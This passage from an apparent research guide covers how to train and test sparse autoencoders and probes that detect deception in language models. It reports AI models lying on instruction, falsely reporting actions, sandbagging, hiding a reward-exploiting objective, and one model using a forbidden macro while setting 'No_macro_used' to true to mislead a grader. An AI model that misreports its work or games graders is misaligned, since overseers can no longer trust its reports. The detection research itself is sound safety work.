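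For deception, a researcher could train the SAE on instructed lies and agent transcripts and reserve social games for testing. Models fine-tuned to conceal something are also suitable for testing, because their activations come from a different model. Some kinds of control text should also be kept out of training, because otherwise a latent may appear not to activate on honest role-play only because the SAE's training text included the same scenes.

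### Width and number of tokens

A wider SAE needs more varied text. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained 96 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. Within each group of runs, they fixed the total number of training tokens but varied how many were distinct, repeating activations to reach the total. For runs with 1.28 billion total tokens, the table shows the smallest number of distinct activations that brought explained variance within 0.005 of the best result.

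| Width | Distinct activations needed | Passes through them |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 |

Repeating activations saves storage: at 8 KiB each, 1.28 billion need about 9.5 TiB, while 160 million need 1.2 TiB. The results come from single runs, and the researchers tested only sizes that differ by a factor of two.

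For rare concepts, following the table could be a mistake. If a concept is present on a fraction *p* of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance that *U* distinct tokens contain no example is

$$(1-p)^U.$$

If a concept occurs at one token in 10 million, a set of 20 million tokens will contain two examples on average and, if tokens are independent, has a 14% chance of containing none. Repeating the set 64 times would present two examples 128 times but add no new ones. The chance of missing the concept is higher in real text, because a concept tends to occur several times in one document and not at all in most others. Missing it would hardly change explained variance. If storage is short, it is better to repeat ordinary text and keep collecting new deception text.

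The misaligned-persona SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, which is few for their width. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width on 8 billion. In the repetition study, doubling the total from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens still raised the explained variance of the widest SAE from 0.711 to 0.720. Someone limited to 500 million tokens could halve the width to 65,536. By the frequency rule, a concept would then have to be about twice as common to get a latent, but adding targeted text can increase its frequency by much more than that.

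### Several runs and a control SAE

Random starting values affect SAEs more for some models than for others. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 shared just over half of their latents, but pairs for Llama 3.1 8B shared only about one in ten, whichever of three datasets they were trained on. If a deception latent appears in one SAE but not another, the difference may therefore come from the starting values rather than the training text.

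A control SAE has the same width, number of training tokens and settings, but is trained on general text in place of the targeted text. Three runs with the targeted text and three without are a reasonable minimum. If all three targeted SAEs have a latent that separates lies from matched controls and none of the control SAEs does, the targeted text is the likely reason. The latents need not point in exactly the same direction, as long as each makes the same distinction. Another SAE trained without conversations would show how much of the gain came from them.

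Several runs multiply the training compute, but the activations only have to be collected once because all the runs can share one stored set. For people who use existing SAEs, McDougall and colleagues released extra runs of some SAEs with different random starting values.

The misaligned-persona study shows why such comparisons matter. Fine-tuning Llama on *good* medical advice also strengthened many of the latents associated with misalignment, though less than bad advice did. This surprised the researchers, who had no confident explanation for it. Without the comparison, they would have attributed the whole increase to the bad advice.

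### Three ways to use the mix

The researcher can train one SAE on the whole mix, fine-tune an existing general SAE, or train a separate small SAE on the targeted text and its controls.

Training on the whole mix gives full control over how often each concept occurs and allows the cleanest comparison with a control SAE. It also requires the most compute, since every run uses the entire token budget.

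Fine-tuning a general SAE on chat data takes less compute than training one on chats from scratch, and may work as well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two and found little systematic difference in how well the latents detected harmful requests, as long as the text included the model's own replies. They recommend fine-tuning on a small amount of chat data. Resetting some of the latents first, to make room for new concepts, made no significant difference. Neither did adding the prompts used to train their classifiers, repeated various numbers of times.

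The second failure is evidence against oversampling, because the added prompts were exactly the kind the researchers wanted to detect. But the failure was in classification, so it doesn't show whether oversampling makes the latents easier to find and read. The textbook and UN debate experiments showed that the amount of fine-tuning also matters.

A separate SAE trained directly on the targeted text is the most exposed to the distortions of narrow data. The training method can make these distortions worse. For example, McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that fired too often, which eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. In a narrow collection, a latent for a lasting state, such as the role of impostor, could easily exceed that limit.

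Training the small SAE on a general SAE's errors avoids some of these problems. The version by Koriagin and colleagues uses only about five latents per token. It has no decoder offset, so a latent has to represent anything the new texts have in common that the general SAE missed. That could include formatting, so controls are needed here too. The new latents were less similar to the existing ones than latents added by other methods were. The small SAE also gave a better balance between general and specialised text than fine-tuning on various mixtures of the two.

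Several such SAEs can be used together. When the researchers added their SAEs for chemistry, Russian text and UN debates at once, explained variance on the debates was 0.770, compared with 0.774 with the debates SAE alone. On general text, it fell from 0.719 to 0.715. Someone looking for deception features could therefore train one SAE for each type of deception and add or remove them separately.

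If the model already has a good general SAE, fine-tuning it and training a small SAE on its reconstruction errors are both reasonable first attempts because they take relatively little compute. Training an SAE on the whole mix takes more, but is worthwhile if the model has no general SAE or if the aim is to measure what the targeted text changes.

### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher has 500 million tokens and an SAE with 131,072 latents. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often these kinds of deception occur.

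| Source | Control SAE | Targeted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 350 million | 320 million |
| Conversations with the model's own replies | 150 million | 150 million |
| Instructed lies | 0 | 5 million |
| Agent transcripts with false reports | 0 | 10 million |
| Matched controls | 0 | 15 million |

The targeted text and its controls take up 6% of the mix, and all of it comes out of general text. Assume that characters in stories lie on one token in 20,000 of general text and one in 100,000 of conversations. The assistant lies on instruction on one token in a million of ordinary conversations and one in 50 of the added lies. An agent falsely reports its own actions on one token in 50 million of conversations and one in 2,000 of the added transcripts. The expected numbers of tokens are then:

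| Type of deception | Control SAE | Targeted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| A character lies in a story | 19,000 | 17,500 |
| The assistant lies on instruction | 150 | about 100,000 |
| An agent falsely reports its actions | 3 | about 5,000 |

If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds at this width and no latents are dead, a concept needs to occur roughly once every 131,072 tokens, or about 3,800 times in this budget. Story lies exceed that frequency in both mixes, while instructed lies are far below it in the first mix and far above it in the second.

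False reports only just pass the threshold of 3,800 tokens. If they were present on one token in 10,000 of the transcripts instead of one in 2,000, there would be about 1,000 such tokens, and reaching 3,800 would take 38 million tokens of transcripts. A solution that needs fewer transcripts is to run each one through the model in full but leave out the activations from long stretches of tool output, such as file listings. The remaining activations still reflect the whole context, and false reports make up a larger share of them. The honest transcripts need the same treatment, or the presence of tool output would distinguish the two groups.

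The token counts also overstate the variety. If each false report is ten tokens long, 5,000 tokens contain only 500 reports. Fifty reports repeated ten times each would give the same count, but an SAE could lower its loss on them by learning the details of those fifty cases.

All this replaces 30 million tokens of general text, or about 9% of it. Most concepts would hardly be affected, but one that occurred 4,000 times in the control mix, all in general text, would occur about 3,660 times in the targeted mix, so by the same rule it could lose its latent.

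## Testing whether a known deception signal is in the dictionary

The clearest way to test a trained dictionary is to start with a deception signal that another method has already found in the same activations, because the researcher then knows what the latents should recover.

Dense probes can supply such a signal. In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they trained the probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them where the model deceived spontaneously, for instance about insider trading. According to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Apollo also tried probes on SAE latents, but the dense probes did better. The dictionary may have lacked part of the signal, or the signal may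 have been spread over too many latents.

### Rebuilding a deception direction

One test, used in the refusal experiment, measures how well a few latents can rebuild a known direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, which reports that experiment, reasons that if a few latents can't do it, the dictionary lacks the relevant concepts or has them "shattered across many latents". For a direction *r* of length 1, the researcher looks for *k* latents, with directions *dᵢ* and weights *wᵢ*, that minimise

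$$\Bigl\lVert r-\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The squared cosine between *r* and the best fit is the share of *r*'s squared length that the latents reconstruct, so a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19% of it unexplained.

The average deceptive activation minus the average honest one is a reasonable choice for *r*, but the weights of a trained classifier can be a poor one. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B with different penalties on large weights. All had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but when two classifiers were compared, the lists of the 30 latents that mattered most to each could have as little as 7% of their combined entries in common.

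Running *r* through the encoder as if it were an activation is also a mistake. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why this misleads. The encoder's offsets suit whole activations, not differences between them. A latent's strength also can't be negative, so the encoder can't represent a decrease in a concept, which deception might involve. It is safer to encode the original activations and then subtract one group's average latent strengths from the other's, or to search the dictionary for the combination of directions that best reconstructs *r*.

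Some of the fit will be due to chance. In a dictionary of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best latent would have a cosine of about 0.07 with any given direction, and the best 32 together would reach about 0.3. Chance fit is higher in smaller spaces. On Gemma 2 2B (2,304 dimensions), 64 random directions would reach about 0.5 at common dictionary widths, so the 0.51 that 64 web-text latents reached for refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. Real latents aren't random, so the researcher should measure the baseline by shuffling the labels "deceptive" and "honest" and testing how well the latents rebuild the meaningless directions that result.

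A latent can also align closely with a known direction but rarely fire. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly when asked whether factual statements were true. Removing a known truth direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of its answers. Removing the 16 latents best aligned with that direction flipped only about 6%, but removing 16 chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%. Someone who ranked latents by alignment alone would have concluded that the dictionary had mostly missed the signal.

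These latents do not represent deception itself. In a test with a similar set of latents, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "true" to "false", and the model's accuracy did not improve.

### Comparing probes

A more direct test trains the same kind of classifier on four inputs:

1. The activation *x*, which gives the dense probe.
2. The reconstruction *x̂*.
3. The latents, first one at a time and then in small groups.
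4. The reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*.

If the probe on the reconstruction does much worse than the dense probe, the SAE has lost part of the signal. If that probe does well but no probe on a single latent does, the signal is spread across several latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows how this can happen in a linear autoencoder. Rotating a latent that carries the whole signal together with a second latent splits the signal between them, but every reconstruction stays the same and a probe that uses both latents loses nothing.

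The researcher must choose latents on one set of examples and score them on another, because a latent can separate a small set by chance. With ten deceptive and ten honest examples, a latent with random activation strengths has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all the deceptive ones first. A dictionary of 131,072 such latents has about an even chance of containing at least one that does.

A classifier can score well on the error alone even if the dictionary contains the deception signal, because the sparsity penalty leaves a little of every represented concept in the error, as in the harmful-biology experiment. In the false-promise example, 0.05 of the original length of 0.3 remains in the error, and a classifier can scale it up.

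Splitting the dense probe's own score is more informative. For a probe with weights *w*,

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

In the false-promise example, a sixth of the signal would be in the error. If the dictionary had no latent for the concept, and no combination of other latents could replace it, the whole signal would be in the error.

Tiwari and colleagues found a case close to that extreme using a published probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Only 26% of the probe's margin (its score relative to the decision boundary) was in the reconstruction, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed about a third of its classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the full activation. They concluded that researchers should check that a dictionary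 carries a probe's signal before drawing causal conclusions from the dictionary's latents.

### Missing, split or mislabelled

Suppose a dense probe separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.96, and the dictionary has 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions. These invented scores illustrate three things that might have happened to the signal.

| Test | Missing | Split | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
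| Dense probe | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Probe on the reconstruction | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best single latent | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Best 32 latents | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Probe on the error | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Share of the dense probe's margin in the error | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| Cosine with the direction, one latent | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Cosine with the direction, 32 latents | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
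| Label of the best latent | Line breaks | Bluffing at cards | Spy fiction |

If the signal is missing from the dictionary, everything that depends on the latents performs poorly, and both cosines are at chance level. The probe on the error performs well in all three columns, so it can't identify this case by itself.

If the signal is split across latents, the reconstruction and the group of 32 score well but each latent alone scores poorly. A latent with a low score can still be useful. For example, a latent that fires on 36% of lies and never on an honest answer has an AUROC of only 0.68, because it can't rank the remaining lies above the honest answers.

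If the latent is merely mislabelled, it will do nearly as well on its own as the dense probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Real results will often fall between these columns. In the image experiment, latents for other things together detected tench fairly well. Similarly, a group of latents for persuasion, secrecy and false statements could detect many lies without any of them representing deception. The researcher can distinguish this from splitting by checking whether each latent fires on honest text. Latents that each represent part of deception should rarely do so, while a latent for persuasion will also fire on honest advertisements.

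### Types of deception absent from the training mix

All these scores could come from cues that examples of one type of deception happen to share, so the researcher should repeat the tests on types of deception kept out of the training mix. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, where it didn't fire on the phrase at all.

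Testing a probe on a new topic isn't enough to show that it detects deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and the probe detected lies about science and history perfectly. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than the lying.

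Dense probes often fail on new types of deception too, so a drop in the latents' scores isn't necessarily caused by the dictionary. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used Apollo's test scenarios with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a dense probe on role-play lies and tested it on three other types, then trained a separate probe on each of those types for comparison.

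| Type of deception tested | Trained on role-play | Trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that hide insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denials of insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained the information each time, but the direction learned from role-play often did not detect it. If a researcher chose latents using role-play lies and those latents scored 0.6 on underperformance, the dictionary might still contain better latents for it. The fair comparison is with a dense probe trained on the same role-play examples. A second dense probe, trained on examples of underperformance, shows how well it can be detected from the activations.

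*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight earlier probes and reports that they differ most in their training data, so it is worth using more than one probe as a reference.

Selecting directions by what they represent can improve a probe's transfer. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and had a language model judge, from examples, which were likely to matter for deception in general. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions closed 78% of the gap between ordinary transfer and the best result they could achieve on insider-trading reports, and 25% of the gap on underperformance. Latents usually come with descriptions, so a researcher could select them the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly dropped latents whose labels looked irrelevant to other concepts, which improved results by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets.

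### Whether a latent fires on its own concept

People usually judge a latent by the passages on which it fires, but those passages can't show what it misses. To measure sensitivity, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that had activated a latent, with no description of the latent, and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

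In a test of a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 latents had labels that predicted their activity well. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new model-written passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. These failures did not result from poor writing by the model. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

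Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. A wider dictionary may therefore contain a deception latent that a narrower one lacks, but that latent may be less reliable.

Tian and colleagues excluded any latent that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens, which would rule out most latents for an assistant's lies. A researcher can avoid this by collecting the passages from deception text. New examples written by a language model need more care, because the language model isn't deceiving anyone when it writes a passage that resembles a lie. It could instead write new situations for the model under study to respond to, and the researcher would count only the responses confirmed to be lies.

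Measuring a latent's sensitivity separately for each type of deception can reveal absorption. If a general deception latent fires on 90% of new examples of bluffing but 10% of new examples of tax fraud, a more specific latent probably fires on the tax fraud examples instead.

### How latents have compared with dense probes

The most direct evidence on deception is the July 2026 study by Moustafa and colleagues, who compared Gemma 2 27B's activations with its Gemma Scope latents. They trained classifiers on DolusChat and tested them on four types of lie from Liars' Bench. They also trained a separate classifier on half the examples of each type and tested it on the other half. These are the AUROCs for simple linear classifiers:

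| Type of lie | From DolusChat: activations | From DolusChat: latents | Same type: activations | Same type: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The DolusChat columns are weak evidence about the dictionary, because two classifiers that both perform near chance will score about the same. The last two columns are better evidence, since there the latents retained nearly all of the detectable signal even though the dictionary was trained on the base model's activations on general text.

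That makes it unlikely that the signal for these lies is entirely missing from the dictionary, but it doesn't show that any single latent is usable, because the classifier had access to all 131,072. The same-type classifiers also used activations from after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, where the signal may be easier to find than while the model is lying.

Google DeepMind's 2025 study of harmful requests suggests another reason for caution, because no single latent could fit even the training examples. Dense probes on Gemma 2 9B were almost perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, with an AUROC of about 0.999. Groups of about 20 latents transferred poorly, and fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only half of the gap with dense probes.

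The researchers also trained probes on the reconstruction. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, these probes scored only 0.002 below the dense probe on familiar kinds of request but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones. After fine-tuning, the gap on unfamiliar kinds was still 0.039. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar kinds of request. The same could be true of the Gemma 2 27B dictionary, and a test on familiar lies would not reveal it.

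Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or it may lack some of them. Or its latents may represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal, which would leave a small group of latents no less vulnerable to those cues than a dense probe.

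Latents might still have an advantage where good examples are scarce, as they are for deception. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in the comparison of 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half the examples, and changed the test text, for example by translating it. They usually picked whichever method did best on a validation set, as a practitioner would, and found that adding latent-based classifiers to the options didn't improve the final score on average under any of these conditions.

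Their study also weakens the harmful-biology experiment's favourable result for latents. As in that experiment, they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. This beat dense probes restricted to the last token on 19.6% of tasks, but on only 8.7% when the dense probes also had a good way to combine tokens.

One of their results is more encouraging for deception, where labels are often doubtful. On a set of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, a single latent for bad grammar seemed to be right where it differed from the labels. A panel of three language models judged about a quarter of the labels wrong. On those sentences, the latent matched the panel much better than did a dense probe trained on the faulty labels.

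Some comparisons outside the training domain favour dense probes less clearly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether models recognise that a question has an answer. Dense probes beat latents within each domain, but the latents transferred inconsistently to other domains.

### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

Peng and colleagues make the main reply to these negative results, arguing that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. In one of their examples, a latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as a model finished writing the first line of a rhyming couplet. This showed that the model had planned the rhyme, which nobody would have found by training a probe for rabbits. They argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery because a researcher who finds a possible concept through a latent can then check for it directly in the data.

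A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a dense probe. The model may build a concept from many basic features, or not represent it at all in the layer under test, whereas a dense probe can combine any number of weakly related features. Someone who replied agreed that the results matter little if the goal is only discovery, but added that SAEs may capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones people want, which would make them much less useful in practice.

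Deception could easily be such a concept. If a model uses separate mechanisms for bluffing, omission and trained denial, a dictionary with a latent for each would describe the model correctly, even though no single latent would match a dense probe for deception in general.

These arguments answer the complaint that a dictionary is useless if a dense probe outperforms it, but they do much less to answer the worry about coverage. Researchers can expose a misleading latent by checking the concept it suggests against the data, but this check doesn't help when a concept has no latent, because the dictionary will never suggest that concept.

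Discovery also depends more than detection does on single latents that people can read. Someone with labelled lies can combine 32 latents into a working detector, but without labels they would probably not notice, while browsing the dictionary, that those 32 belong together. The single-latent tests are therefore relevant to discovery too. If a dictionary has no readable latent for a kind of lie that a dense probe detects easily, the lack of a latent for another kind of lie is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

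## Estimating what is missing without a list of concepts

Testing whether a dictionary contains a known deception signal does not show how many signals remain undiscovered. No test can fully show this, because coverage is a share of a total, and a total exists for sets such as the London boroughs but not for the concepts in a model.

The total also depends on how finely someone divides the concepts. A dictionary that represents bluffs and white lies but not trained denials covers two concepts out of three, or 67%. If the list divides white lies into ten kinds and the dictionary represents all ten, coverage rises to 11 out of 12, or 92%, even though trained denials are still the only gap.

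There may not be one correct list. Ghosh and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that all dictionaries with the lowest possible average loss contain the same directions, in any order. A unique list would require this, but they do not show that a real model's activations meet the condition. Partial checks can still reveal gaps, though they can't measure how much is missing in total.

### What the reconstruction error contains

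One place to look for missing concepts is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A searcher can compare the SAE's explained variance on web pages, ordinary conversations, deceptive transcripts and matched honest ones. If explained variance is much lower on the deceptive transcripts than on the honest ones, the dictionary probably lacks something common in the deceptive text. The comparison should use tokens at similar positions, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct and short chats would otherwise seem better covered than long agent transcripts.

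If the two scores are close, the searcher has learned little. Suppose a component is as faint as the falsity in the false-promise example, and the SAE misses it on one token in 50. The average error would rise by only 0.04% of the activation's squared length. The web-text SAE in the refusal experiment explained about 5 percentage points less variance on chats than on web text, so ordinary differences between texts would easily hide an effect this small.

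In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAE reconstruction error consists of. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations from the Pile. The map explained about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE.

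In the false-promise example, the activation was (2.0, 0.3) and the error was (0.1, 0.3). The 0.3 is in the error because no latent covers that direction. As long as no other latent fires, this part of the error equals the activation's second number, so a linear map can predict it perfectly. The 0.1 comes from the encoder's offset. It is the same whether the commitment has a strength of 1 or 2 but falls to zero when there is no commitment, so a linear map can't reproduce it exactly. Error from a missing feature therefore tends to be linearly predictable, while error from the SAE's own imprecision mostly isn't.

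Two further results from Engels and colleagues fit this explanation. In the middle layers, with L0 held fixed, wider SAEs had less linearly predictable error but about the same amount of unpredictable error, as would be expected if they were learning features that had previously been in the predictable part. The researchers also trained two new SAEs, one on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable on an automated test. Both differences are small, so the unpredictable part may contain some unlearned features too.

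This does not mean that the dictionary lacks half of the model's concepts, because the error depends on how often and how strongly the missing features are active, as well as how many there are. One missing feature that is present on one token in ten adds as much to the average squared error as a million equally strong ones that are each present on one token in 10 million.

The predictable part can also include dense activity, which is variation spread over so many directions that no sparse dictionary could learn it. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the error was dense and how much the SAE had introduced. To check their method, they built artificial activations from the latents of a real SAE, hid some of the latents and added known amounts of two kinds of noise. Their estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method did not work as expected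 on artificial activations built from random directions. It therefore relies on the unlearned features being arranged much like the learned ones, which is hard to check.

The sample is also too small to cover rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a 2% chance of appearing even once in 247,000 tokens. The finding that half of the error is predictable must therefore apply to fairly common things. Repeating the analysis on deceptive transcripts would help, but it would take a lot of them, because the linear map has millions of weights for a model with thousands of dimensions. Engels and colleagues used 150,000 activations to fit it without overfitting.

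The reconstruction error is more useful for deciding where to look. Engels and colleagues found that wide SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. A searcher can therefore run a narrow SAE on deceptive transcripts, read the passages it reconstructs worst, and expect a wider SAE of the same kind to reconstruct them poorly too. This will find large missing components but not faint ones like the false promise.

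### Two dictionaries from the same text

Retraining the SAE with different random starting values is another check. If two runs learn different latents, each may be missing something that the other found.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,072 latents for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents in one run had a match in the other under the strict matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues later used.

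Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest match the procedure found in the other run was a latent for characters inside longer words, often in non-English text, and the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1. A searcher's chance of finding the citation latent would therefore have depended on the starting values, and the same could be true of a deception latent.

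This check requires runs that really differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same random seed, so similarities among them may overstate how reliably SAEs find the same latents.

#### A capture–recapture estimate

Ecologists have a way to estimate a total from two incomplete samples. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If 30% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. With catches of size *n*₁ and *n*₂, and *m* fish in both, the estimated total is

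$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For the two Llama dictionaries, this gives

$$\frac{131{,}072^2}{0.30\times 131{,}072}\approx 437{,}000.$$

By this reasoning, the MLP block has about 437,000 features and each dictionary covers 30% of them. This calculation is only an illustration. Paulo and Belrose do not make it, and another of their experiments shows that it can't be right.

They trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M. The first two shared 42% of their latents, which would imply a total of about 78,000 features. If every SAE independently caught 42% of the features, a latent found in one SAE would have a 0.58⁸ chance, or about 1.3%, of being missed by all eight others. But about 35% of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the others. The nine SAEs therefore contained about 103,000 unmatched latents, more than the estimated total number of features.

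One reason for the failure is that some features are much easier to catch than others. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run, while those that fired least tended to appear in only one. There were exceptions, including many unmatched latents that fired fairly often.

The estimate is too low when some features are more likely to be found than others. If a model has 100 common features that every run finds and 900 rare ones that each run has a 10% chance of finding, each run finds about 190 features, and two runs share about 109. The formula then gives a total of 331 instead of 1,000.

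The worst case is a concept that never occurs in the training text, because no choice of starting values will help an SAE learn it. Two SAEs trained without conversations could learn the same latents and both lack one for an assistant lying to its user. Repeating the run on the same text measures only the effect of chance, so it can't replace a control SAE trained on different text.

Another problem makes the estimate too high. Unmatched latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. Take a four-dimensional part of the activation space in which one SAE has a latent along each axis. Another SAE could use these four directions instead:

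$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

They are also at right angles to one another and span the same four dimensions, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any axis, and a match requires 0.7. So the two SAEs would have no matches, and the formula would give an infinite total.

There is some evidence that this happens in real SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that change from run to run carry little information useful for reconstruction or prediction. They also cluster in low-dimensional parts of the activation space, and the same parts recur across runs, so the variation looks more like different ways of dividing up the same space than like noise.

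This is only partly reassuring for someone looking for deception. A latent for a rare or faint concept also contributes little to average reconstruction, so an unstable latent could still be worth finding. People interpret individual latents, not the space a group of them spans. If deception lies in one of these ambiguous regions, one run might have a readable latent for it while another has four mixtures that nobody recognises.

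One problem makes the estimate too low and the other makes it too high, so 437,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The estimate for the same model would also vary with the type and width of the SAE, since Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs, and that wider SAEs agreed less. Extra runs are better used to look for latents that the first run missed and to check whether a promising latent reappears.

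### Descriptions in ordinary language

When Anthropic concluded that its SAE for Claude Mythos Preview lacked a latent for grader awareness, the evidence came from a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain the method. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

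1. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately, and trains the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately from those descriptions. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance. A description can include anything the verbaliser can express in words, so the method doesn't depend on a fixed list of latents.

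Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description treated the situation as a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. In internal coding sessions, which were not tests, they flagged 2 of 50 responses, both from conversations about designing evaluations.

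Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were within noise.

The method has also found apparent deception that nobody had listed in advance. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning.

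#### A direct comparison with an SAE

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the method with an SAE on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from synthetic documents describing a fictional study. In earlier work, an AI investigator could uncover the hidden objective with an SAE whose training text included those documents, but failed with an SAE trained without them.

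This time, the researchers trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on generic text that excluded the documents. Investigators using the natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

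These experiments are good evidence that an SAE's training text can determine whether it has a latent for a hidden objective. They are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model and so had already learned from the documents. The layer also mattered, since a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models.

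#### Where the choice of text still matters

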